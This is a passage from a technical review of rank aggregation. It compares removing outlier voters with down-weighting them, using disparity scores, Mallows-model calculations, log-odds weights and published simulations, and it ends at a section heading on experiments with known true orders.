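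How often the majority is wrong depends on the questions. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) asked people to choose between two answers and state their confidence, then paired their answers without letting them talk. When the questions were typical of their subject, such as which of two European countries has the larger area, the more confident member's answer was right more often than the better member's. Koriat also had people compare lines and shapes, and included many deliberately misleading items. On the items most people got right, the more confident member was right 86% of the time, against 82% for the better member. On the items most people got wrong, the more confident member was right only 20% of the time, against 32% for the less confident one.

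Koriat did not filter or weight people by agreement, but found that their confidence followed how many others gave the same answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Keeping outliers who say they are sure would therefore not reliably protect an expert who dissents. When two people disagree about whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, the one who says Sydney is likely to be more confident.

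### What holds under weaker assumptions

Disparity can partly separate good voters from bad ones even if nothing is known about the pattern of errors. For numerical answers scored by squared distance, Meir and colleagues prove that a voter whose fault level is more than nine times the average has a higher expected disparity than any voter with a below-average fault level. The guarantee fails for any smaller multiple. Suppose the true value is 0 and almost everyone answers 1, so the average fault is about 1. One voter answers −1, with a fault of 1, and another answers 3, with a fault of 9. Both are 2 away from the crowd, so they have the same disparity.

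In *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery for Rank Aggregation*, Meir, Amir and colleagues reduce the multiple from nine to three for rankings. In their example, the true order is a, b, c, and the crowd almost unanimously submits a, c, b, which gets one of the three pairs wrong. One voter submits b, a, c, which also gets one pair wrong, and another submits c, b, a, which gets all three wrong. Both of these ballots differ from the crowd's on two pairs.

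Even with the smaller multiple, the guarantee is weak in practice. It covers no one once the average voter gets a third of the pairs wrong, because no voter can get more than 100% wrong. For four items and φ = 1/2, the average voter's share of wrong pairs, u, is 0.27, and the guarantee covers only voters who get more than 82% wrong. It covers a random voter, who gets half the pairs wrong on average, only if u is below one sixth.

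Stronger results are available if there are just two kinds of worker, good ones and spammers, each with their own fault level and bias. Spammers have the higher expected disparity in any of these cases:

- The good workers have no bias, and the spammers' share is below the difference between the two fault levels divided by twice the square of the spammers' bias. If the good workers make no errors at all, any share below one half is small enough.
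- Spammers make up no more than half of the workers, and their answers scatter more widely around their own average than the good workers' answers do. A spammer bias no larger than the good workers' is enough to ensure this.

Meir and colleagues don't state the limit of one half in the second case, but their proof depends on it. If nearly everyone is a spammer and the spammers share a strong bias, the few good workers are the outliers. Random voters are easy to detect because their ballots scatter as widely as possible. Reversed voters are as consistent as accurate ones, so they can be detected only when they are a minority.

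All of this assumes that workers answer independently. Meir, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery*, acknowledge that a group submitting similar answers, for strategic reasons or otherwise, raises its own weights. Suppose seven of ten voters work independently and each get 30% of pairs wrong, while the other three copy a single random ballot. A copier's expected disparity is 0.39, because two of the other nine ballots match it exactly, and an independent voter's is 0.45. A filter would therefore tend to remove independent voters first, even though they are the majority. Voters who rely on the same mistaken source have the same effect unintentionally, and language models with similar training may too.

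Meir and colleagues suspect that poor workers' errors are somewhat correlated in real data too. They address this by repeating the calculation, each time giving more weight to the workers who looked reliable in the previous round. They explain that such methods come to rely on "the largest and most consistent set of workers". This helps if those workers are good, but makes the result worse if they share a mistake. They also note that methods based on the covariances between workers can sometimes identify a cartel.

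### Three ways to score an outlier

A simpler score than disparity is the distance from a voter's ballot to the aggregate. *Quantifying consensus of rankings based on q-support patterns* (Xue, Lin and colleagues, 2019) uses another score, based on ordered pairs such as "A above B". A pair is a shared pattern if at least q voters' ballots contain it. A voter's consensus score is the percentage of the ballot's pairs that are shared patterns, and a voter whose score is too far below the average is an outlier.

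An example by Meir and colleagues shows how the scores differ. Five simulated voters rank five items whose true order is A, B, C, D, E. Borda and Kemeny both return A, B, D, C, E, with C and D swapped. The table lists the disparities from the example and adds the other two scores. Distances are the number of item pairs, out of ten, that two rankings order differently.

| Ballot | Distance to true order | Disparity | Distance to aggregate | Consensus score, q = 4 |
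|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 70% |
| A, B, C, E, D | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 70% |
| A, B, D, C, E | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 70% |
| A, D, B, C, E | 2 | 2.75 | 1 | 60% |
| B, A, E, D, C | 4 | 3.25 | 3 | 60% |

Ranking the voters by disparity puts the two least accurate last, in the right order, but disparity understates how much the voters differ in accuracy. The last voter makes four times as many errors as the first and has a disparity only 1.3 times as high.

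Distance to the aggregate misjudges the fourth voter, making them appear more accurate than the first two. The first two each side with a minority of two against three on two pairs, while the fourth stands alone against four on whether B is above D. Distance counts each of these disagreements as one pair. Disparity takes the size of the majority into account, so opposing four people counts more than opposing three. Distance to the aggregate also reflects the aggregate's mistakes, so the third voter scores a perfect 0 for making the same error as the aggregate.

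With q = 3, a bare majority, a pair would count whenever the ballot sided with the majority, so the consensus score would be equivalent to the distance to the aggregate. Raising q to 4 excludes the three pairs on which the voters split three to two. That is sensible if close splits mostly reflect noise, but in this example it also leaves the last two voters tied.

The last voter is the outlier by both disparity and distance to the aggregate. Removing that voter leaves C and D tied under both Borda and Kemeny, which is better than ranking them in the wrong order but does not recover their true order.

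Meir and colleagues prove that when numerical answers are combined by averaging, disparity and distance to the average lead to the same weights. For rankings the two differ, and weights based on disparity generally gave more accurate aggregates in their tests. They did not remove any voters in these tests.

### How little a short ballot reveals

The theorem concerns expected disparity, and a single ballot can be far from its expected value. The following figures are new calculations from the Mallows model with φ = 1/2. In the example, 30% of voters are random and the rest are ordinary, everyone ranks four items, and a filter removes anyone who reverses at least 4 of the 6 pairs in the true order. This filter has an advantage over any real one because it uses the true order.

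Nine of the 24 possible ballots are at distance 4 or more (five at distance 4, three at 5 and one at 6), so the filter removes 37.5% of random voters. It also removes 8.6% of ordinary voters, who sometimes submit such ballots honestly. The random voters' share falls only from 30% to about 23%, and more than a third of the people removed are ordinary voters.

| Ballots and cut | Random voters removed | Ordinary voters removed | Random share afterwards |
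|---|---|---|---|
| Four items, 5 or more of 6 pairs | 16.7% | 2.2% | 27% |
| Four items, 4 or more of 6 pairs | 37.5% | 8.6% | 23% |
| Four items, 3 or more of 6 pairs | 62.5% | 23.8% | 17% |
| Five lists of four items, 13 or more of 30 pairs | 77% | 7% | 9% |
| Eight items, 10 or more of 28 pairs | 86% | 8% | 6% |

A stricter cutoff on four-item ballots removes more random voters, but nearly half the people it removes are ordinary voters. Longer ballots, or several short ones from the same voter, separate the two groups much better, because each extra pair is another chance for a random voter to get the order wrong.

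Real voters can be noisier than this. Xue and colleagues analysed four tasks in which roughly 800 online workers each ranked four pictures by the number of dots in them. The majority ordered all six pairs correctly in every task, so a worker's agreement with the majority was also the worker's accuracy. The average worker was right on only 59% of pairs in the hardest task and 71% in the easiest, so u is between 0.29 and 0.41. In the hardest task, the formula gives a perfect voter a disparity of 0.41 and a random voter 0.50.

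With 800 workers, an average over the others is precise enough for such a gap to be useful, but with a panel of ten it is much less precise. If every pair is equally hard and each voter has a 59% chance of ordering it correctly, most of the other nine voters will be wrong on 29% of pairs. On those pairs, a right answer adds more to a voter's disparity than a wrong one.

### Why agreement rises after filtering

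Because the true order is unknown in practice, a filter has to compare voters with the aggregate or with the other ballots. The random voters it keeps are those who happened to agree with that reference, so as a group they are biased toward it.

Suppose 24 voters each submit a different one of the 24 possible orders of four items. Every pair is tied 12 to 12, and the ballots contain no information. We break the ties by picking any order, say A, B, C, D, and remove the nine ballots that differ from it on at least four pairs. Of the remaining fifteen ballots, nine rank A above B, ten rank A above C, and twelve rank A above D. Both Borda and Kemeny return A, B, C, D, with a clear majority on every pair. If we had picked D, C, B, A instead, the same procedure would have supported that order by the same margins.

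Filtering can also weaken support for the correct order when the ballots do contain information but the provisional aggregate has a mistake in it. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, the aggregate is B, A, C, D, and the filter again removes voters who disagree with the aggregate on four or more pairs. It keeps 75% of random voters who put B above A, but only 50% of those who put A above B. Among ordinary voters with φ = 1/2, it removes 16% of those who put A above B and only 5% of those who put B above A. If 30% of voters are random, filtering cuts A's lead over B from 23 percentage points to 16. With a correct aggregate, it would have raised the lead to 35.

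In a large electorate, A still wins, so filtering again from the new aggregate would correct the mistake. When a small panel's provisional aggregate ranks B above A, it is usually because the panel's ballots happen to favour B. Filtering then removes mostly A's supporters, which makes the error harder to undo.

In both cases the surviving ballots agree with the aggregate more than the original ones did, so higher agreement after filtering is not evidence that the filter worked. On the dot tasks, Xue and colleagues' method flagged the exact reverse of the true order and three orders close to that reverse. Deleting these ballots raised the average consensus score (in a version that also compares the gaps between items) from 0.38 to 0.42 on the hardest task and from 0.47 to 0.49 on the easiest. Xue and colleagues conclude that this increase confirms their method's effectiveness, but deleting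 the lowest-scoring ballots nearly always raises the average score, whether those ballots are right or wrong.

Here the deleted ballots were bad because the majority was right. That also means the pairwise majorities already gave the true order before the deletion, so there was no mistake for filtering to correct. Xue and colleagues leave the effect on aggregation to a later paper. Kurvers and colleagues avoided the circularity by choosing people on one set of cases and scoring them on another, against answers from outside the group.

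## Removing a voter compared with counting the voter for less

An organiser who knows each voter's accuracy still has to decide what to do with the less accurate voters. The smallest case has one pair of items, three voters who err independently, and a simple majority vote.

If the voters are right with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. That is the sum of 32.4% (all three are right), 43.2% (the best voter and one other are right) and 3.6% (only the two weaker voters are right). The best voter alone is right 90% of the time, so dropping the other two helps. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the majority is right 82.6% of the time, and dropping the two weaker voters lowers this to 80%.

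The weaker voters change the result only when both oppose the best voter, and the side with the higher odds of being right should then win. A voter with accuracy 0.9 is right nine times for every mistake, which gives odds of 9. Two voters with accuracy 0.6 have odds of 1.5 each, and because they err independently, their odds multiply to 2.25 when they agree, so the best voter should win. In the other panel, the best voter's odds are 4 and the two weaker voters' odds multiply to 5.4, so the weaker voters should win.

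Removing only one of the two weaker voters makes the result less accurate than removing both or neither. The two remaining voters can tie, and if a coin toss breaks ties, their joint accuracy is the average of their separate accuracies, which is 75% in both panels. In the first panel, accuracy falls from 79.2% to 75% when one weak voter is removed, then rises to 90% when the other is removed too.

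*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) includes a theorem that adding members who are less accurate than the existing average can make a group more accurate, as long as the new members are right more than half the time on average. However, by a formula in the same review, it takes about 50 voters who are right 60% of the time to match 11 who are right 70% of the time.

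### The optimal weight

Because the odds of agreeing voters multiply, their logarithms add. The best way to settle a pair is therefore to give each voter the weight

w = log((1 − f)/f)

where f is the voter's chance of getting the pair wrong, and to choose the item with the larger total. This is the rule that Young applies to voters of unequal accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit it to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), who proved that no other rule errs less often. The proof assumes that the voters err independently, that either item is equally likely to be the better one, and that the organiser knows each f. According to Meir and colleagues, Grofman, Owen and Feld trace the rule to several papers from the 1960s and 1970s. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, derive it too, and go on to ask what changes when voters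 influence one another.

Berend and Kontorovich also show that a panel using these weights has a small chance of error only if a total they call the committee potential is large. Each voter adds (1/2 − f) × w to this total.

| Chance of error f | Optimal weight | Contribution to the committee potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
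| 0.7 | −0.85 | 0.17 |

Filtering sets a voter's weight to zero, which is exactly right only at f = 0.5, when the voter is guessing. It discards the little information a voter at f = 0.45 provides. It also discards all the information from a voter at f = 0.7, who is as useful as one at f = 0.3 once the organiser reverses the ballot. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) acknowledges that choosing a sub-committee of experts is a narrower method than weighting them. It considers one expert who is right 60% of the time and another who is right 10% of the time. Dropping the second expert gives 60% accuracy, while doing the opposite of what that expert recommends gives 90%.

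For voters who are better than chance, optimal weighting is often only slightly more accurate than good filtering. With three such voters, the best filter is as accurate as the optimal weights, because any positive weights lead to either majority rule or one voter deciding alone. An example in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) has two voters who are right 90% of the time and others who are right 60% of the time. With three of the weaker voters, a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time. The best filter removes two of the three and is right 91.8% of the time. The optimal weights let the weaker voters decide only when the two strong ones disagree, and are right 92.7% of the time.

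Removing voters who are barely better than chance loses even less accuracy. Suppose two voters who are right 55% of the time join the panel of three who are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time. With equal votes, accuracy falls from 82.6% to 78.5%. Removing the two brings it back to 82.6%, and weighting all five voters correctly gives 82.8%. Most of the gain comes from no longer giving the weak voters a full vote, and it matters little whether they get a small weight or none.

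### From one pair to a whole ranking

Weighted Kemeny consensus multiplies the distance to each ballot by the voter's weight and picks the ranking with the smallest total. If every voter follows a Mallows model with a separate φ, weights of log(1/φ) make this ranking the most probable true order. Since φ = (1 − p)/p, where p is the voter's accuracy on a single comparison in Condorcet's procedure, this is again the log-odds weight. Calculating the log-odds from the voter's overall share of wrong pairs instead gives nearly the same ratios between weights. For four items, a voter with φ = 0.5 should count 3.1 times as much as one with φ = 0.8, and the share of wrong pairs gives a ratio of 3.0.

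Meir and colleagues knew of no optimality result for voters of unequal accuracy and give an approximate one. Their version of Kemeny takes a weighted majority on every pair, then picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of these majorities. They state that its expected distance from the true order is at most twice that of any other estimate. The factor of two allows for majorities that form a cycle, which no ranking can fully match. But in the proof they judge each pair only by the votes on that pair, although votes that put B above C and C above A are also evidence about the order of A and B. The proof therefore establishes the bound only relative to rules that decide each pair separately.

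Meir and colleagues use the same weights as a heuristic for the Borda count, which no comparable result covers. Giving a ballot a weight of 2 in a Borda count is the same as counting it twice, as Irurozki, Pérez and colleagues point out in *Rank aggregation for non-stationary data streams*. They study voters whose preferences change over time, and they give older ballots less weight. They prefer this to keeping only the latest ballots, partly because old ballots remain good evidence about pairs of items whose order hasn't changed. The same argument applies to a voter who is biased about one item and reliable on the rest.

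### When the weights are guesses

All of this assumes the organiser knows how accurate the voters are. In practice, the organiser has to estimate their accuracy from a short record, and a mistaken extreme weight can make the result less accurate than equal weights would.

The table below gives new calculations for three voters and one pair. The organiser has seen each voter answer five earlier questions with known answers. The filter removes anyone who got two or fewer right, and a coin toss breaks ties. The weighting multiplies each vote by the log-odds of the voter's record, which reverses the votes of anyone who got fewer than half right. A voter with a perfect record has infinite weight and overrules anyone whose weight is finite.

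| True accuracies | Equal votes | Filtering on five answers | Weighting on five answers | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 81.9% | 90.0% |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 78.4% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 78.4% |

Weighting gains 2.7 points when the voters differ a lot. When they don't, it loses 9.2 points and does slightly worse than asking one voter. The loss is mainly due to luck, because exactly one of the three equal voters has a perfect record 35% of the time, and under weighting that voter then decides the result alone. Filtering loses less in the panel of equal voters because it counts the remaining voters equally.

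Berend and Kontorovich prove that no rule based on such records is best for all possible accuracies. For short records they propose a milder weight, the share of right answers minus one half, which is never infinite. It hardly helps in the two panels above, where it gives 81.2% and 69.7%. They also show how long a record is enough to make log-odds weights reliable. For ten voters who are each right 70% of the time, about 2,000 answers per voter put every weight within 0.5 of its true value with 95% confidence. This estimate is cautious, but a ballot of four items contains only six pairs.

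Estimates can also be biased. In *Towards Group Learning* (2022), judges estimate an expert's accuracy by how often they expect to agree with the expert. A judge who is right 60% of the time expects to agree with a 90% expert only 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), so gives the expert a weight of 0.32 instead of 2.20. A judge who is right 40% of the time gives the same expert a weight of −0.32.

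Uneven weights also make the result noisier, even when they are correct on average. Irurozki and colleagues multiply a ballot's weight by ρ each time a newer ballot arrives. With ρ = 0.9, their Borda count adapts to a swapped pair after seven new ballots on average, but it is about as precise as a Borda count of 19 equally weighted ballots. With ρ = 0.99, it needs 69 new ballots and is about as precise as a count of 199.

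Weights can be less accurate when the electorate is large. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* calls the optimal weights problematic in real life and instead studies bounded weights with random errors. It concludes that even these can lead almost any large electorate to the right answer when its voters are too inaccurate for simple majority rule. This helps little with a small group, such as a jury of seven.

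### Weighting by proximity

Meir and colleagues' algorithm estimates the weights from the ballots alone, with no earlier record. It keeps every voter, so it is a form of weighting. It works as follows:

1. Compute the distance between every two ballots, as a share of all pairs.
2. Average each voter's distances to the others to get the voter's disparity.
3. Estimate the crowd's average fault level, u, as half the average disparity.
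4. Estimate each voter's fault level as (disparity − u)/(1 − 2u), or 0 if this is negative, which inverts the disparity theorem.
5. Give each voter the log-odds weight for that fault level, and run any weighted voting rule.

A voter who disagrees with the others on half the pairs, as a random voter does on average, gets a weight of zero. A voter who disagrees on more than half gets a negative weight. So the algorithm comes close to filtering out random voters without anyone choosing a cutoff.

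The iterated version repeats step 2, giving more weight to voters who looked reliable in the previous round. A voter's weight in judging the others is the highest disparity in the group minus the voter's own. The most distant voter therefore has no weight in judging others in the next round, but that voter's ballot still counts at the end. Meir and colleagues prove that shifting weight towards better voters improves the fault estimates, given many questions and independent errors. Some panels of language-model judges use a related method, a Bradley-Terry model that estimates each judge's reliability along with the items' scores.

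The earlier example of five voters ranking five items shows what can go wrong on a small panel. The true order is A, B, C, D, E, but both Borda and Kemeny put D above C.

| Ballot | Pairs wrong, out of 10 | Weight from true errors | Proximity weight | Proximity weight, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 1 | 2.20 | 1.64 | 1.84 |
| A, B, C, E, D | 1 | 2.20 | 1.64 | 1.84 |
| A, B, D, C, E | 1 | 2.20 | 2.26 | 2.46 |
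| A, D, B, C, E | 2 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.96 |
| B, A, E, D, C | 4 | 0.41 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Total for C above D | | 4.39 | 3.28 | 3.67 |
| Total for D above C | | 3.99 | 4.70 | 5.46 |

Weighting voters by their true errors recovers the true order. Weighting them by proximity to the other voters does not, because the voter closest to the others gets the largest weight and, like the majority, wrongly ranks D above C. The second round of weighting increases D's lead, because it moves the fourth voter, who also ranks D above C, ahead of two voters who are more accurate. Removing the last voter instead produces a tie between C and D.

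Weighting is also not a safe compromise when the majority may be wrong. In the seven-ballot example, the algorithm gives each of the five majority voters a weight of 2.71 and each of the two dissenters 0.44. Borda then returns A, B, C, D, the same ranking as when the dissenters are removed, so if the dissenters are right, both methods make the same mistake.

Meir and colleagues also compared methods on simulated yes/no questions, with 15 questions per worker. They measured how much each method reduced the error compared with equal weights, as a percentage of the reduction achieved by weights based on the workers' true errors. With 12 workers, proximity weighting achieved 36% of that reduction, while iterative belief propagation, a more elaborate method, increased the error by 77% of the same amount. With 30 workers, proximity weighting achieved 64% of the reduction and iterative belief propagation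 achieved 26%.

### Rules that limit outliers without identifying them

Some methods reduce the pull of extreme ballots without estimating anybody's accuracy, so they cannot give the wrong person an extreme weight.

Kemeny consensus limits an outlier's influence without removing the voter, since each ballot moves a margin by only one vote. But it withstands fewer exactly reversed ballots than Borda does. It also counts a voter who is 90% accurate the same as one who is 60% accurate, and it can be slow to compute on long lists.

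Local Kemenization is a substitute that needs less computation. Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors proposed it in 2001 for merging search engines' results. It starts from any aggregate and swaps two neighbouring items whenever a majority prefers the opposite order, until no such pair remains. Each swap reduces the total distance to the ballots by the majority's margin, so the process must end. In the seven-ballot example, one swap changes Borda's order from B, A, C, D to A, B, C, D, because five of the seven voters prefer A to B.

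When the majorities contain no cycle, local Kemenization produces the Kemeny consensus. When they contain a cycle, the result depends on the starting order. Suppose four voters submit A, B, C, two submit B, C, A and three submit C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3 and C to A by 5 to 4. If the starting order is B, C, A, local Kemenization doesn't change it, because a majority supports the order of each adjacent pair. Yet this order places B above A, against the largest majority. Its total distance to the ballots is 14, compared with 10 for the Kemeny consensus, A, B, C.

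Median rank limits the influence of outliers differently. If an item's median place is third, moving it from fifth to tenth on one ballot doesn't change the median. But places are whole numbers, so small panels often produce ties, as with C and D in the five-ballot example. Median rank can also contradict a majority. If three voters place X first, fourth and third, and Y second, fifth and first, two of the three prefer X, but Y has the better median.

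Goibert and colleagues report ties when votes are close. Their method, Downward Merge, starts from an aggregate such as the Kemeny consensus and treats each item as its own group. For each run of neighbouring groups, it finds the most lopsided vote between any two items in the run. The run qualifies for merging if that vote is within a chosen threshold of an even split. The method merges the qualifying run with the most lopsided vote into one tied group, and repeats until no run qualifies.

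Downward Merge starts with the most lopsided of the acceptable votes, so it can reach groupings that merging the closest vote first never produces. In Goibert and colleagues' example, 52% of voters prefer B to C, 51% prefer C to D and 70% prefer B to D. With a threshold of two percentage points, merging the closest vote first ties C with D, and B cannot join them because 70% of voters prefer it to D. Downward Merge ties B with C at this threshold, and C with D at a threshold of one point.

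Ties make the result less detailed. On the five ballots, a threshold of ten percentage points turns the wrong order of C and D into a tie, but it also ties A with B, which the voters had in the right order by the same three votes to two. At a threshold of 50 points everything ties, so no attacker can overturn the result, but it gives no information about the order. A panel that has to name one winner may not be able to use ties.

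Goibert and colleagues tested the method on distributions of ballots over four items, including randomly generated ones, and found large gains in robustness for a negligible increase in average distance to the ballots. Part of that gain comes from one of their two distance measures, which counts an attack that turns a reported tie into a strict order as no change. They scored the rankings against the ballots, not a true order, so their tests show that the aggregate is harder to manipulate but not that it is more accurate.

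## What simulations with planted outliers show

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true order and decides which voters are bad, so both are known. In each of 100 trials, Le Caillec and colleagues drew 100 ballots over eight items from a Mallows model with φ = 0.5, replaced 30 of them with bad ballots, and counted how many of the 28 pairs of items each aggregation rule ordered wrongly. They compared only rules and didn't test filtering or weighting. But a filter can't reduce a rule's error below zero, so the error is also the most that filtering could remove.

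| Rule | Wrong pairs, 30 random ballots | Wrong pairs, 30 ballots centred on the reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Copeland | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Median rank | 1.04 | 1.26 |

### Random voters in a crowd of 100

With 30 random ballots included, Kemeny's ranking put an average of 0.06 pairs in the wrong order. The reported spread fits six trials with one wrong pair and 94 with none. Even a filter that removed exactly the 30 random voters could therefore reduce this average by at most 0.06 pairs.

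The Mallows model gives nearly the same number, and it also gives the error after perfect filtering, which Le Caillec and colleagues did not simulate. An ordinary voter puts two neighbouring items in the right order two times in three and a random voter one time in two, so on average 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 61.7% of voters support the right order. The majority in a sample of 100 still gets a pair wrong about 0.9% of the time, which makes an average of 0.06 wrong pairs over the seven neighbouring pairs. With only the 70 ordinary ballots left, the same calculation gives about 0.015.

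Borda gains more than Kemeny from removing random voters. A random ballot puts two given items three places apart on average, so each random voter adds or subtracts more points than an ordinary voter, who puts the top two items 1.93 places apart. Under the model, Borda's error is 0.25, as in the simulation, and falls to about 0.05 when all the random voters are removed. Kemeny's error is roughly that low with the random voters still included, so in this setting switching from Borda to Kemeny reduces the error about as much as identifying and removing every random voter.

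Median rank has a different problem, which is that random voters spread their places evenly and so pull the medians of good and bad items towards the middle. In a very large crowd with 30% random voters, the eight medians are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7, so the second and third items tie, as do the sixth and seventh. An arbitrary tie-breaking rule gets one of these two pairs wrong on average, which is close to the 1.04 in the simulation. More voters would not help, but removing the random ones would separate the medians again. The separation at the top would be narrow, because the best item comes first on only 50.2% of ordinary ballots.

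### Ballots centred on the reversed order

The paper describes the second kind of bad ballot in two ways. The appendix text sets φ to 0 for these ballots, which would make all 30 exact reversals of the true order. The results caption states only that they come from a Mallows model centred on the reversed order and that the setup is otherwise the same, which suggests φ = 0.5.

The reported errors fit the caption. If all 30 ballots were exact reversals, the right order of two neighbours would have only 47% support, and the majority would order them wrongly about 80% of the time. Kemeny would also do worse than Borda, because 30% is above Kemeny's threshold for exact reversals and below Borda's, but in the results Kemeny does better. With φ = 0.5, support for the right order is 56.7%, and Kemeny's predicted error is about 0.6 pairs, close to the reported 0.58. Another experiment in the same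 paper explicitly uses a Mallows model with φ = 0.6 for the reversed voters, so noisy reversals would be consistent with the paper's approach elsewhere.

This matters for reading the table, because its second column describes noisy opponents of the true order and not the more damaging exact ones.

Removing all 30 opponents here would cut Kemeny's error from 0.58 to about 0.015. The opponents are also easy to find, because an ordinary ballot differs from the true order on 5.3 pairs on average and an opponent's ballot on 22.7. A cutoff at half the pairs would misclassify fewer than one ballot in a hundred. Reversing the 30 ballots instead of removing them would reduce the error slightly more.

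### How accurate a filter has to be

Real filters also remove some ordinary voters. Suppose a filter removes 30 of the same 100 ballots, 30 of which are random. If it picked them blindly, about nine of those removed would be random. By the same calculation, Kemeny avoids losing accuracy only if at least 18 are random. Below that, losing the ordinary ballots hurts accuracy more than removing the random ones helps. The threshold stays close to six in ten whether the filter removes ten ballots or fifty.

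The earlier cutoff for eight-item ballots meets this requirement, since about 82% of the ballots it removes are random. The cutoff of four pairs for four-item ballots barely meets it, at 65%. The calculation treats the ordinary ballots that a filter removes as typical, but they are the ones furthest from the reference order. When that order is right, they are also the least accurate ordinary ballots, so the calculation slightly overstates the harm of removing them.

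### The share of outliers and the size of the crowd

Le Caillec and colleagues also varied the share of bad ballots from 1% to 45%, this time using exact reversals of the true order. They simulated 3,000 voters ranking seven items, with φ = 0.6. There was no central count. Instead, voters in a network repeatedly averaged their scores with a neighbour's. Early in this exchange, Copeland's rule failed at smaller shares of bad ballots than Borda did, but later it had smaller errors. Both rules tolerated much larger shares than the paper's cautious guarantee covers. The results changed little when the bad voters kept repeating their ballots instead of updating their scores.

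In a smaller version, they looked for the lowest share of reversed ballots at which at least one trial put a pair in the wrong order. With seven items, this share was 12% for 500 voters, 4.7% for 250 and 1% for 100 under both rules. The 1% figure was the smallest share they tried, and errors would probably have appeared even without outliers. Assuming that they measured errors against the true order, as in the main experiment, 100 ordinary voters with φ = 0.6 get some neighbouring pair wrong in about 3% of trials, so at least one failure in 1,000 trials is practically certain. For small crowds, the measure therefore picks up ordinary noise rather than the effect of outliers.

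Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah prove in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* that, for a family of rules that follow pairwise majorities, the number of ballots needed to overcome ordinary noise in the Mallows model grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. A hundred voters are plenty for eight items at φ = 0.5, which is why Kemeny's rule left so little for a filter to correct.

In a panel of ten with three random voters, the majority puts two neighbouring items in the wrong order 23% of the time, compared with 17% for the seven ordinary voters alone. Over seven neighbouring pairs, perfect filtering would correct about 0.4 of a pair on average, roughly nine times as much as in the crowd of 100. But with only ten ballots, a filter also has much less data to work with.

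### When most of the crowd is guessing

Meir and colleagues simulated a harsher population, in which only 20% of voters are good (φ = 0.3) and the other 80% are spammers with φ = 0.99, barely better than random. The table gives new calculations of how often a majority in this population puts two neighbouring items in the wrong order, first with everyone voting and then with only the good voters.

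| Voters | Good voters among them | Wrong, all ballots | Wrong, good voters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 36% | 23% |
| 30 | 6 | 26% | 8% |
| 100 | 20 | 12% | 0.5% |

The possible gain is largest for mid-sized groups, at 18 percentage points with 30 voters. The smallest group has too few good voters for a reliable majority. In very large groups the spammers' votes cancel out, and with 1,000 voters both error rates are close to zero.

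These gains come from a filter that is given the spammers' identities, whereas the proximity weighting that Meir and colleagues tested has to infer them from the ballots. With 30 voters and seven items, a good voter's disparity is only about 1.2 pairs lower than a spammer's, because both are compared mostly with spammers. By a rough estimate, a spammer looks more accurate than a good voter about one time in ten.

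Their numbers for a similar population come from yes/no questions, not rankings. Each voter answered 15 questions, and good voters were right 80% of the time and spammers 48%. As before, the comparison is with the improvement that weights based on the voters' true errors would bring.

| Method | Share of possible gain, 12 voters | Share of possible gain, 30 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by distance to the aggregate | 3.9% | 8.8% |
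| Proximity weighting | 6.3% | 18.2% |
| Proximity weighting, iterated | 9.5% | 28.3% |

The shares rise with the number of voters but stay well below the 36% and 64% that plain proximity weighting achieved when accuracy varied smoothly, with no separate group of spammers. So the method recovers the smallest share of the available gain when most voters are guessing, which is when an organiser would most want it to work.

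For rankings, Meir and colleagues drew ballots from Mallows models and ran ten voting rules, with at least 1,000 samples for each combination of settings. Proximity weighting improved nearly every rule, simple rules by a lot and Kemeny by a little. In one comparison, the single most trusted voter's ballot beat an unweighted Kemeny consensus of all voters. The 80% population shows how this can happen, since one good voter there orders two neighbours wrongly 23% of the time, while a majority of all 30 voters does so 26% of the time. Adding weights to the error-correcting rule of Procaccia and colleagues helped mainly in small groups.

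This test of weighting also involves some filtering, because Meir and colleagues did not allow negative weights in their experiments. A voter estimated to be worse than chance therefore got a weight of zero, which amounts to removal. The experiments do not show how much of the gain came from removing these voters and how much came from weighting the rest.

### The designer chooses the errors

How the rules compare in these simulations depends on the kind of bad ballot planted. Suppose the 30% of bad voters in the first experiment instead submitted targeted ballots, with the second-best item first and the best item last. In a large crowd, Borda would then put the best item in a virtual tie for third place and get two or three pairs wrong, while Kemeny would get one pair wrong. With random ballots, both rules would return the true order in a crowd that large.

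The worst-case attacks that Goibert and colleagues study do not depend on this choice, but we cannot learn from them how often voters behave that way. A spammer's ballot on a crowdsourcing site may well resemble a random one, while the ballot of a juror with a favourite probably resembles a targeted one. Finding out which is more common requires data from real voters.

The designer also chooses how the good voters err. In both sets of simulations, they err independently around the true order. Neither set includes a group of ordinary voters who share a mistake, or a minority who know better. The ballots in the second experiment of Le Caillec and colleagues would be the same if the 30 opponents were the accurate voters and the other 70 had the order reversed. Kemeny would then get 27.4 of the 28 pairs wrong, and removing the 30 outliers would raise the error to almost 28.

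## Experiments in which the right order is known

Simulations cannot show which errors real voters make, so researchers ask people to rank items whose true order the experimenters know, such as pictures with different numbers of dots, and score the aggregate ranking against that order. Most of these experiments changed the voting rule or the voters' weights, and very few removed any voters.

### Dots and sliding puzzles

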